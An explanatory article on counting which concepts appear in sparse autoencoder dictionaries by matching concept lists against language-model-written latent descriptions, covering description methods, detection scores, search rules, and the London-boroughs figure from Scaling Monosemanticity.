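# Matching concept lists to sparse autoencoder latents through written descriptions

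## Latents, their written descriptions, and what a coverage count claims

Matching a concept list to sparse autoencoder latents is a way to find out which concepts researchers have identified inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that breaks the model's internal activity into a large set of units called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a country, or a type of mistake in computer code. Large SAEs have millions of latents, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers have another language model write a short description of each. They can then search the descriptions for each concept on a list and report the share they find, which is called the coverage count.

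In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic gave a well-known figure of this kind. Studying the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, they found latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough on request. The meaning of such a figure depends on what a latent is and where its description comes from.

### Activations and latents

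A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and updates it at every layer. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, each list has 768 numbers.

The lists hold much information about the text, but single units in the model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Position*, a paper about what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give this difficulty as the main reason for the interest in SAEs. They define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that a given text may or may not have. Researchers hope that a latent, unlike an ordinary unit, will track one concept.

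An SAE takes the list for one token, written *x*, and rebuilds it from parts:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The right-hand side is the encoder, which has a pattern *w* and an offset *c* for each of the *F* latents. It multiplies *x* by the pattern, adds the offset, and sets any negative result to zero. This gives *f*, the latent's activation on that token. The left-hand side is the decoder, which has a direction *d* for each latent. It scales each direction by the latent's activation and adds the results to a constant *b*. The sum should be close to the original *x*.

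Suppose the encoder computes 3.1 for a latent on the word "Camden". The latent then activates with strength 3.1 and adds 3.1 times its direction to the sum. If the encoder computes −0.7, the activation is zero and the latent adds nothing.

Training penalises the distance between the rebuilt list and the original, and also the total amount of activation. The second penalty leads the network to activate few latents at a time. Some SAEs instead keep only the few largest activations and set the rest to zero. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, which had about 34 million latents, that is fewer than one in a hundred thousand.

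This sparsity makes it possible to describe a latent, because the places where a rarely active unit responds often have something in common. One latent in the 34-million SAE activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. Its weaker activations are more mixed and include references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Saying that a latent "activates on" a word means only that its number is above zero there. The concept a person would name usually fits the strong activations better than the weak ones.

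The set of latents in one SAE is its dictionary. Many papers call latents "features". A dictionary gives an incomplete account of the model. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest SAE were also dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only the remaining latents, roughly 12 million, could receive a description.

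### From activating texts to a short phrase

The usual way of writing descriptions comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Before SAEs were in wide use, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons, the ordinary units of a model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version for SAE latents. Their version is convenient to follow because they published the prompts.

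The first step was to run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE and record where each latent activated. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never activated on the sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. A latent without activating texts gets no description, so a search through descriptions cannot find it, whatever it might respond to in other text.

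For each remaining latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, put double angle brackets around the words on which the latent activated, and listed the strength of each activation after the snippet. The earlier method of Bills and colleagues gave the explainer, the language model that writes the description, a column of tokens and numbers. The marked-up snippets are closer to something a person would read.

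The explainer's task is then to describe what the marked words and their surroundings have in common. In one worked example in the prompt, the snippets have "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The last step tests the explainer's description on other snippets.

The explainer outputs a short phrase because its prompt requires a concise answer and rules out lists of possible interpretations. Short descriptions are easier to search or skim, and Paulo and colleagues believe they are generally more useful. But the format also requires a short answer for latents that may not have one. OpenAI noted in its account of the neuron work that a neuron may behave in ways too complex to describe succinctly, or may represent a concept people have no word for. The same limit applies to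 latents that don't track a single concept.

This kind of phrase also describes only the texts that activate a latent, not how the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

The procedure is cheap, which is why large public collections of descriptions exist. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at 200 dollars. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000 dollars with earlier methods.

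The best-known collection is on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents. One entry is latent 1554, from a dictionary of 12,288 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Its full description, written by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, is "locations in London". The latent is active on 0.060% of tokens. The page lists a text sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, so if the percentage refers to that sample, this description summarizes about 1,900 activations.

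The same page lists words that the latent makes more likely to come next, including "Underground", "Calling", "borough", "Bridge", "Whale" and "Mayor". Most of these often follow "London". London Calling is an album by The Clash, and the London Whale was a trader whose losses made headlines in 2012. So the latent may well respond to the word "London" itself, more than to Camden or Greenwich. Someone could naturally write the same description in either case, so a reader would need to look at the activating texts to tell which is right.

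A latent's description also depends on which model writes it. The entry for London used a modified form of the method of Bills and colleagues. Neuronpedia's page for that method, *oai_token-act-pair*, shows descriptions of one latent of Google's Gemma 2B by three OpenAI models. GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo also described locations and proper nouns, but GPT-4o mini wrote that the latent responds to discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. A researcher searching the descriptions for place names would find this latent with the first two explainers but not with the third.

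### Testing a description: the detection score

Descriptions vary in quality, and the most common check is the detection score. A judge, usually another language model, sees the description and a mixture of snippets, only some of which activate the latent. The judge predicts which ones do, and the score measures how often it is right.

EleutherAI used a mixture of 50 activating snippets and 20 random ones on which the latent does not activate. If a judge given the description "locations in London" picks 40 of the 50 and wrongly picks 1 of the 20, it has recognised 0.80 of the activating snippets and rejected 0.95 of the others. The detection score is the average of the two, 0.875. EleutherAI used this average, called balanced accuracy, because the groups differ in size. A judge that picked every snippet would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%, without using the description, but its balanced accuracy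 would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Paulo and colleagues used 100 snippets of each kind, so the averaging is unnecessary. They drew ten activating snippets from each tenth of the range of strengths, so that a description could not score well by fitting only the strongest activations. The median score was about 0.74, and the middle half of the latents scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Random descriptions had a median of 0.51. A typical description therefore carries information about its latent, but a judge who relies on it still gets about a quarter of the snippets wrong.

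The score is imprecise. In a sample question from the prompt used by Paulo and colleagues, the judge has to sort five snippets using a description about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the answer key, a snippet about tackles and guards counts as a match and one about a defensive end does not, though a careful human reader might well have treated both the same way. The random snippets are also seldom close to the latent's subject, so an overly broad description can still score well.

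Bills and colleagues had used a more demanding test. Their judge predicted how strongly a neuron would activate on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Out of 307,200 neurons, OpenAI counted over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took the top 0.6% of descriptions and treated each as a prediction of when the neuron would activate. The precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not happen. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents score much better than neurons, but it still seems unwise to take a high score as proof that a description is accurate.

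### What the explainer does not see

An explainer given forty 32-token snippets gets only 1,280 tokens from a sample of 10 million. Many explainers get less, and mostly the strongest activations. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and used the top 20 for each neuron. Neuronpedia's newer *np_max-act-logits* method provides 24 tokens around the strongest activation, along with the ten words that the latent promotes most. An explainer that got only the strongest examples for the Golden Gate Bridge latent would have no evidence of the other monuments.

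Paulo and colleagues avoided this by sampling snippets from the full range of activation strengths, but the snippets are still too short to show when a latent depends on a longer stretch of text.

The other large gap is text on which the latent does not activate. The basic procedure gives the explainer almost none of this text, only the unmarked words around the marked ones. Some methods add inactive passages for contrast. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, gives the explainer six passages on which a latent is most active and six on which it is inactive, and asks for two candidate names. Six passages are still a very small sample of the text on which a latent is inactive.

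A latent can have a high-scoring description and still fail to activate on many texts that resemble its activating examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts closely resembling a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored 0.9 or higher on an automated test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

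To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, Tian and colleagues asked human raters to compare them with the originals, without saying which were which. The raters called 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the imitations seem to have been good. About 6% of these well-described latents respond to only part of what a reader would expect, and the activating examples don't show this. A latent described as "locations in London" might not activate on half the places in London.

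### What the count claims

The coverage count itself is simple arithmetic. A researcher fixes a list of concepts in advance, and a judge decides for each one whether any description in the dictionary names it. Each such decision in favour is a match. The count is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed concepts with at least one match}}{\text{all listed concepts}}$$

If the list has 40 districts of London and the judge finds at least one matching description for 22 of them, coverage is 55%. Camden counts once even if three latents match it. This matters because SAEs often spread one concept over several latents. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single dictionary for several language models, reports two latents for the word "United" and warns that the number of latents overstates the number of concepts.

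Coverage of 55% means that, for 22 of the 40 districts, this judge decided that at least one latent in this dictionary has a description naming the district. One explainer wrote the descriptions from one selection of snippets. The three descriptions of the Gemma latent suggest that a different explainer may produce a different figure for the same SAE.

People usually want to know how many of the districts have a latent that responds specifically to that district, which is a stronger condition than having a latent whose description names it. In a false match, the description names Camden but the latent responds to something else, or to much more than Camden. In a miss, a latent does respond specifically to Camden but the search doesn't find it, perhaps because the description uses other words or the latent has no description. False matches raise the coverage count and misses lower it, so the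 errors partly cancel and the count can be about right even when many of the individual decisions are wrong.

Even an error-free count would describe only the dictionary, and the model may represent many more concepts. Templeton and colleagues stress that a missing latent does not mean missing information, because several latents can specify a concept together. In their example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, the activations may still represent the boroughs that had no latent of their own through combinations of latents.

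A match also doesn't establish that the model uses the concept. *VASAE* (2026), which names each latent after the word in the model's vocabulary whose direction is nearest, treats a name as "a preliminary indexing tool" and warns that a named latent can make an interpretation look more complete than it is. The same warning applies to written descriptions.

### Reading descriptions or scoring activations

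The main alternative is to ignore the descriptions and score activations on labelled examples. For the concept "Camden", a researcher would collect texts that mention Camden and texts that do not, run them all through the model and the SAE, and look for the latent whose activations best separate the two groups. This tests what a latent does rather than what an explainer wrote about it, but it requires labelled texts for every concept on the list. Peng and colleagues describe two large studies that used this method. One assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The other generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Neuronpedia offers simpler versions of both methods for its more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Users can search by similarity to the description, or enter a text and see which latents activate most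 strongly.

Reading descriptions is mostly a practical choice. The explainers' descriptions are already written and public. A list of several hundred concepts needs no labelled texts, and a researcher can add a concept just by typing it.

Matching through descriptions also gives some protection against spurious matches, because a latent gets credit only when two independently written texts agree. The explainer wrote its phrase without access to the concept list, and whoever drew up the list had not seen the phrase. If both contain "Camden", the match is unlikely to be chance. Labelled examples offer less protection because the researcher picks the best latent out of thousands or millions. One of them may separate the Camden texts from the rest because the Camden texts happen to use British spelling or mention markets. An explainer shown that latent's activating texts would probably have described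 spelling or markets, and the latent would get no credit for Camden.

The protection depends on how good the description is, though, and the people who build tools for searching latents do not rely on descriptions alone. *ConceptViz* (2025), a system for exploring concepts in language models, notes that researchers typically filter latents by similarity of meaning and then examine the remaining ones closely, and that descriptions need checking against activations. Neuronpedia's developers warned early on, in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, that a latent's most strongly activating examples can be misleading, and they let users type in a new sentence to see whether the latent responds as its description would suggest.

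## Preparing the concept list and searching the descriptions

An explainer starts from a latent and looks for words that fit it, while a coverage count starts from a named concept and looks for a latent. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, treats these as separate tasks. Baker works on image generators, where researchers find a concept's latents by running the model and comparing activations. Baker considers this to require too much computation for lists of dozens or hundreds of concepts. Searching written descriptions avoids most of that computation, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher words the list and on the rule for deciding that a description matches.

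### Writing the list

A name is often ambiguous. Barking is a district in east London and also the noise a dog makes. Camden is a London borough and also a city in New Jersey. The researcher therefore has to write a one-line gloss giving the intended sense of each name, such as "Camden: a borough in north London". A judge can use the gloss, as can anyone who checks the matches later, though a simple word search can't.

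Published concept lists vary in how clearly they specify what each entry means. AutoDetect, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, defines each of its 116 skill categories with a handful of test points, 715 in all. Under "numeric format: scientific notation", for example, one test point is whether the model can convert ordinary numbers into scientific notation. This specifies the meaning more clearly than most glosses would, and much more clearly than a list of single words like "panda" and "cat".

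The researcher then adds aliases, which are other names for the same thing. "The Square Mile" is an alias for the City of London, the capital's financial district. Aliases need the same care as the names, because each one can also have unwanted meanings.

The list's level of detail is harder to get right, because dictionaries differ in how finely they divide a subject. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a smaller one for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They paired a Llama latent described as "Explaining time requirements and duration" with a broader Gemma latent, "Dates and numeric sequences". The Llama dictionary also has a latent for "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The list entry "cooking times" will therefore have an exact match in the Llama dictionary,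 but perhaps only a loose one in the Gemma dictionary. The entry "time" would probably match latents in both. Coverage can therefore rise or fall with the list's level of detail, even when the dictionary stays the same.

The decision that affects the count most is whether to accept descriptions that are broader or narrower than the concept. If the only relevant latent for the list of 40 London districts has the description "locations in London", coverage is 100% when broader descriptions count and zero when they don't. Narrower descriptions raise a similar question, since "stalls at Camden Market" refers to only part of Camden.

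A researcher can reasonably accept or reject descriptions that are broader or narrower than the concept, but should decide before looking at any descriptions, because it is tempting to accept the closest of several near misses. It is safer to grade each match as exact, broader or narrower and report the three counts separately, so that readers can apply their own rule.

The researcher also needs a reason for dropping any entry, since this changes the denominator. Bohacek and colleagues used a list from garak, a toolkit for finding security and safety weaknesses in language models. They kept 11 of the list's 33 categories because the others test ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, which their method does not analyse. This reason is clear and unrelated to which categories were easy to match. But a figure of 100% for garak then covers only those 11 categories.

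### Three ways to search

The table shows the results of applying three search rules to four pairs of concepts and descriptions. The pairs and their similarity values are invented. Under the breadth rule, which was fixed in advance, a description must name the concept itself, and broader descriptions do not count.

| Concept and gloss | Invented description | Right answer | Word match | Similarity, threshold 0.5 | Judge with a rubric |
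|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking: a district in east London | "sounds dogs make, such as barking and howling" | No | Yes | Yes (0.57) | No |
| City of London: the capital's financial district | "the Square Mile and its banks" | Yes | No | Yes (0.61) | Yes |
| Camden: a borough in north London | "neighbourhoods and landmarks in London" | No | No | Yes (0.64) | No |
| Greenwich: a district in south-east London | "time zones and clock settings" | No | No | No (0.38) | Yes, if the rubric is loose |

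A **word match** returns every description that contains the concept's name or one of its aliases. An ordinary laptop can search tens of thousands of short phrases this way in less than a second.

The program should search for whole words, because otherwise "cat" matches "locations" and "categories". It should also allow for plurals. Even then, it wrongly matches the place name Barking to a description of dog noises, because the word is the same, and fails to match the City of London to a description that calls it the "Square Mile". Adding "Square Mile" as an alias would fix the second error but not the first. Word matching is still a useful first pass, even for researchers who plan to use a better method, because anyone can see why a description matched.

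**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The input to the search is the embedding *u* of the concept and the embedding *v* of each description. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions matter. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same for short lists such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Their numerator is 3 and their lengths are about 2.24 and 1.73, so their similarity is about 0.77, out of a maximum of 1.

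The output is a number for every pair, so the researcher has to choose a threshold, written τ. A concept counts as found if its best description exceeds the threshold:

$$\max_{j}\; \cos(u, v_j) > \tau$$

Embedding search still takes little compute, because the model processes each description only once and the later comparisons are simple multiplication. It finds the City of London without an alias. Its typical error is to accept descriptions that are only related to the concept. For example, Camden and "neighbourhoods and landmarks in London" are close in meaning, but the similarity score doesn't measure whether one is part of the other. If the researcher embeds the name "Barking" by itself, descriptions of dog noises will probably also pass. Embedding the name with its gloss should help.

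A threshold of 0.5 may also be strict with one embedding model and lax with another, and a one-word concept may score differently from a long gloss. Dictionary size matters too, because the rule uses the best score among all descriptions, and adding descriptions can raise that score but never lower it. A dictionary with a million latents is therefore likely to show higher coverage than one with ten thousand at the same threshold, even if many of the extra descriptions are poor.

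**A judge with a rubric.** Here the input is the concept with its gloss, one or more descriptions, and a rubric, meaning written instructions for deciding. The output is a yes or no, or a grade. It is by far the most expensive rule, since a language model has to read every pair, but it is the only one of the three that can apply a decision about breadth. A rubric for the table might read:

> Answer "yes" only if the description names the concept in the sense given by the gloss. Answer "no" if it names a larger group that includes the concept, or something that is only associated with it. Answer "no" if the description is too vague to decide. If you are unsure, answer "no".

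Without the part about association, the judge could easily accept the description of time zones as a match for Greenwich because of Greenwich Mean Time. Language models have learned many such connections, so a judge's typical error is to accept a description that is related to the concept but doesn't match it.

A worked example for each grade is also worth including in the rubric, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). There, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, compares a new description of a latent with an existing one, which is close to matching a concept, and gives a grade from 1 to 5. In the examples, dogs and cats against farm animals gets a 2, jazz musicians and concerts against music in general gets a 4, and Shakespeare's plays against works by Shakespeare gets a 5. Using this scale for a coverage count requires a cut-off. A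 cut-off of 4 would count narrower descriptions like the jazz one as matches, but a cut-off of 5 would probably exclude most of them.

Under the same rubric, the judge should choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. This leniency suited the rubric's original purpose, since two good descriptions of one latent may differ in wording. In a coverage count, it would inflate the result.

The judge's prompt needs an instruction about vague descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) selects latents with a single clear meaning, using a prompt that instructs the judge to be conservative about explanations such as "things", "terms" or "important words", and about broad comma-separated lists. A list is acceptable only if its terms describe one property. The judge in that study is also given examples of activating text, so such an instruction is probably even more useful when the description is the only evidence.

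Li and colleagues tested whether such judges agree with people. They gave one person 100 comparisons, each with two new descriptions and the existing descriptions they were meant to reproduce, and asked which new description was better. The person and the judge gave the same answer in 64 cases, counting ties. Agreement was 81.25% with partial credit for near agreement, and the two preferred opposite descriptions in only 3 cases. These results are encouraging, but they only cover ranking. A coverage count requires a yes or no for each pair, and a judge could rank descriptions as a person would but still accept weaker matches.

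### Similarity search with two long lists

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, used embedding similarity on a large scale. They built SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool for browsing dictionaries. It shows only latents related to a list of concepts the user has loaded, because a map of every latent would be too crowded to read and many latents are of low quality.

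Yan and colleagues tried two concept lists. The first comes from THINGSplus, a collection curated by people, and has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories such as mammals and food. Most of the concepts are concrete, like "panda" and "breadsticks", and a concept can belong to more than one category. The second list, called Subjects, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. Mathematics, for example, includes algebra, geometry and calculus. They used a language model to write the Subjects list. A language model also wrote the descriptions, so the two may share habits of wording, and a match with this list may be somewhat weaker evidence than a match with a list that people wrote.

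The dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs. Yan and colleagues used the ones for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 65,000 latents for each of the model's 26 layers, and took the descriptions from Neuronpedia. For each concept and layer, the tool sends a request to Neuronpedia, which embeds the concept and compares it with the embedded descriptions. The tool keeps latents with a similarity above 0.5 by default, but the user can change the threshold. A bar chart shows how many concepts the tool found in each layer.

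Yan and colleagues don't explain why they chose a threshold of 0.5 or report how many of the retrieved latents were right. This matters little for browsing, because a user can ignore an irrelevant latent. In a count, however, that latent may be the only reason a concept appears as found. Anyone using the tool's bar chart as a measurement would first need to check a sample of matches on both sides of the threshold.

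Some indirect evidence suggests that the matches are informative. The tool places latents on its maps according to their directions, which do not depend on the descriptions. In early layers, the latents that matched food and those that matched electronic devices were mixed, while in deeper layers they formed clearer groups. Random matches would not produce such groups, so at least in the deeper layers, many of the latents that matched food probably are related to food.

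But this evidence is about whole categories and is weaker for single concepts. One small group on the map combined sugar, honey and bee, which shows that related topics sit close together. A search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News. The academic subjects also formed less distinct groups. Yan and colleagues suggest that abstract fields are harder to separate, but poorer matches might produce the same pattern.

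They name description quality as a key limitation, because the reliability of the retrieved latents depends heavily on it. Li and colleagues give an example of a badly wrong description. One latent in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia describes it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". A search for "algorithms" would probably return this latent, and a search for "contrast" would not, whichever threshold the researcher chose.

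Such errors may not be rare. Li and colleagues had people examine 100 cases in which their judge had given a new description the lowest score. The low score was due to a noisy or wrong existing description in 43.5% of the cases, and to a mistake by the judge in 11%. These were the worst-scoring cases, so the share of bad descriptions in the whole dictionary should be much lower.

### Why a judge needs a shortlist

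It would be natural to skip the embeddings and have a judge read everything. The number of pairs makes this impractical. Taking "65,000" as 65,536, the nearest power of two, the THINGSplus list gives

$$1{,}448 \times 65{,}536 \approx 95 \text{ million pairs per layer}, \qquad 95 \text{ million} \times 26 \approx 2.5 \text{ billion pairs}$$

The Subjects list adds another 2.9 billion.

Comparing every concept with every description is manageable with embeddings. The model has to embed about 1.7 million descriptions once. If each embedding has 1,000 entries, the comparisons for THINGSplus take about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish in seconds. A judge that processed 1,000 questions a second would need almost 29 days and, at 100 tokens per question, would process about 250 billion tokens.

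Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, had the same problem when they matched latents in different layers of a model. They left language-model selection out of that comparison because choosing among all pairs was too costly. In a second test, groups of 200 latents did not fit into the context window of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model they used. The model could handle the smaller task of judging 100 sampled pairs in each set-up, which they ran five times because its ratings fluctuated.

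The usual solution is to combine the rules. A fast search first picks, say, the 20 most similar descriptions for each concept in each layer, and the judge evaluates only those. For THINGSplus, this leaves 28,960 pairs per layer, or about 750,000 in total, which the judge from the example above would finish in under 13 minutes. The first search could also use activations, as in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

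The disadvantage is that the judge can't choose a latent that the first search leaves out. If the 20 candidates include the right latent for only 90% of the concepts that have one, the judge can find at most 90% of them. The first search should therefore keep everything that either word match or embedding similarity finds, and use a low threshold, which does little harm because the judge will check the results anyway.

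A shortlist also reduces false matches, though perhaps by less than expected. A concept counts as covered if the judge accepts even one description, so each extra description is another chance for an error. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one unrelated description in 10,000. Over 65,536 latents, that gives six or seven false matches per concept in a single layer, and almost every concept would appear covered. A shortlist of 20 leaves far fewer chances for error, but it contains the descriptions most similar to the concept, which are the easiest to accept by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of them, and the errors are independent, about 64% of the concepts with no true match will still get at least one false match. Accuracy therefore still depends on the rubric, even though a shortlist makes the judging practical.

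### Full coverage in *Competency Gaps*

Bohacek and colleagues put the entire dictionary into the prompt instead of a shortlist. Their paper is mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. They use latents as a very detailed list of topics to find those that the benchmarks neglect or that a model handles badly. To compare their results with those of other evaluation tools, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro connect each tool's categories with latents.

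The prompt contains all the descriptions and all the categories. For each category, the model names the most representative latents, up to a fixed limit, or leaves the entry blank if none correspond. With 116 AutoDetect categories and about 16,000 Gemma latents, this replaces nearly 1.9 million questions about individual pairs. Bohacek and colleagues noticed that with such long prompts, the model did slightly better when required to repeat both the number and the description of each latent.

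The judge found at least one latent for every AutoDetect category and all 11 garak categories, in both the Gemma dictionary and the larger Llama one. It also found at least one for each of the seven qualities, such as creativity and specificity, that a tool called Arena-Hard-Auto checks for in test questions. Bohacek and colleagues ran that last comparison on the Llama dictionary only. The judge was allowed to leave an entry blank but did not do so in any of the 261 cases.

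Some matches are clearly good. For "analysis: derivatives", the Llama matches include "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation", and the Gemma matches include "mathematical expressions involving derivatives". Others are much looser. One Gemma match for "length constraint: summary" is "specific terms related to classification, guidelines, or categories". One for algorithm design is "words and phrases related to improving and refining processes or methodologies".

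A loose match doesn't distort the count when the category also has a good one. The garak category "donotanswer", which tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil, is a more serious case. The Llama matches include "The assistant should reject the user's request on ethical grounds", which is almost exactly the concept. The five Gemma matches that the paper lists include references to bans, mentions of rules and regulations, and "interrogative forms and expressions of uncertainty", and none of the five mentions an assistant or a refusal. There may be better matches that the paper doesn't list, but on this evidence the Llama dictionary has a latent for refusing requests and the Gemma dictionary has only latents for related topics, even though the coverage figure is 100% for both.

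So a result of 100% does show that the dictionaries have descriptions somewhere near every category on these lists. A dictionary with nothing about mathematics or code would presumably have left some entries unmatched. The result also fits the purpose of the comparison, which was to find latents that could stand in for broad categories of skill.

The result can't show that each category has its own latent, and it can't be used to rank the two dictionaries, since both are at the maximum. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation either, because the same model judged both with the same prompt. The prompt requests "corresponding" and "relevant" latents without specifying how close the match has to be. Among thousands of descriptions, at least one will nearly always be relevant to a category as broad as creativity. The option to leave an entry blank only helps if the judge has a criterion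 for using it. Including a few decoy categories with no plausible latent would have shown whether the judge ever left an entry blank.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the criterion matters more than judges' general tendency to say yes. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each latent as relevant or irrelevant to each of 12 benchmarks. It received the descriptions in batches of 20, along with definitions of all the benchmarks. A latent counted as relevant if activating on it would plausibly help or hurt accuracy.

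In the Gemma dictionary, the share of relevant latents ranged from 8.2% for WinoGrande, a narrow reasoning test, to 53.1% for Natural Questions, a set of open-ended factual questions. In the Llama dictionary, it ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande to 34.5% for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy. The judge therefore usually marked latents as irrelevant, and did so more often for narrow tests than for broad ones, as one would expect if its decisions depended on the descriptions.

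Yet even the lowest Gemma share amounts to 1,320 latents. If the 12 benchmarks were entries on a concept list and relevance counted as a match, each would have well over a thousand matches, and coverage would be 100% for any dictionary even roughly similar to these. Bohacek and colleagues offer relevance as a criterion for filtering a dictionary before studying a benchmark, and it is sensible for that purpose. But it is far too weak for a coverage count, and the prompt for matching categories used a criterion that was not much stricter.

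### Clinical queries and medical images

Matching through descriptions also has uses outside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, using about 910,000 CT and MRI images. A model that takes both images and text as input wrote descriptions of the latents. A language model then picked the latents whose descriptions matched a doctor's query. The system combined the typical activations of these latents into a search pattern and retrieved the images closest to it.

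Wesp and colleagues demonstrated this with one query, for a CT scan of the abdomen in an elderly patient. With DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, the dictionary had three latents specific to abdominal CT, and the system retrieved abdominal CT images but did not capture the patient's age. With BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images, no latent was specific to abdominal CT, so the language model chose latents with mixed CT and MRI descriptions, and the system returned images of the chest.

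## Anthropic's coverage study: activation first, description second

The medical search system picked latents by their descriptions and used their activations afterwards. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the source of the figure for London's boroughs, Templeton and colleagues reversed this order. For each concept, they used activations to find a handful of candidates, then read only the descriptions of those. Anthropic published the study in May 2024 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026. The model is now old, but this is still the best-documented coverage count that relies on descriptions. The paper gives its rule for accepting a match and shows how coverage changes with dictionary size.

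### Five candidates for each concept

The researchers first gave Claude 3 Sonnet, the model under study, a prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", where "The physicist" is the gloss. They recorded which latents activated on the final token, then had the same model describe what each of the five most strongly activated latents responds to. Finally, a person read the five descriptions and decided whether any of them specifically indicated the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part.

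A list of 200 concepts with five candidates each needs at most 1,000 descriptions per dictionary. A person can read that many short phrases in a day or two, so the study did not need a language model as judge.

An example elsewhere in the paper illustrates how such a shortlist can mix a concept's own latent with broader ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent in the largest dictionary is the one for the bridge itself. The second responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, the third to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the fourth to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the fifth to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The first would clearly pass, the third might, depending on how the explainer worded its description, and the other three are too broad.

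### "Such as" and "especially"

Under the study's rule, a description can be narrower than the concept but not broader. A footnote gives a borderline example for the concept Richard Feynman. The description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" does not count, but with "especially" in place of "such as", it counts "just barely".

The distinction makes sense. "Such as" presents Feynman as one example, so the latent may respond just as strongly to Oppenheimer, while "especially" implies that it responds most to Feynman. But the rater can't tell from the description whether that is true. The explainer's choice of word probably depends on how many of the snippets it saw mentioned Feynman, or perhaps only on style. A second run on the same latent could produce the other word and reverse the decision.

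Templeton and colleagues add that most cases were much clearer than this one. They don't report how many were close or whether a second rater would have agreed. They credit one researcher, Hoagy Cunningham, with running the analysis and labelling the latents. A single rater may well be more consistent than several, but we don't know how much the result depends on one person's judgment.

On a short list, a few close cases can change coverage a lot. London has 32 boroughs, so each one accounts for about three percentage points. If five of the matches depended on a word like "especially", a slightly stricter explainer would have lowered coverage from 60% to about 44%.

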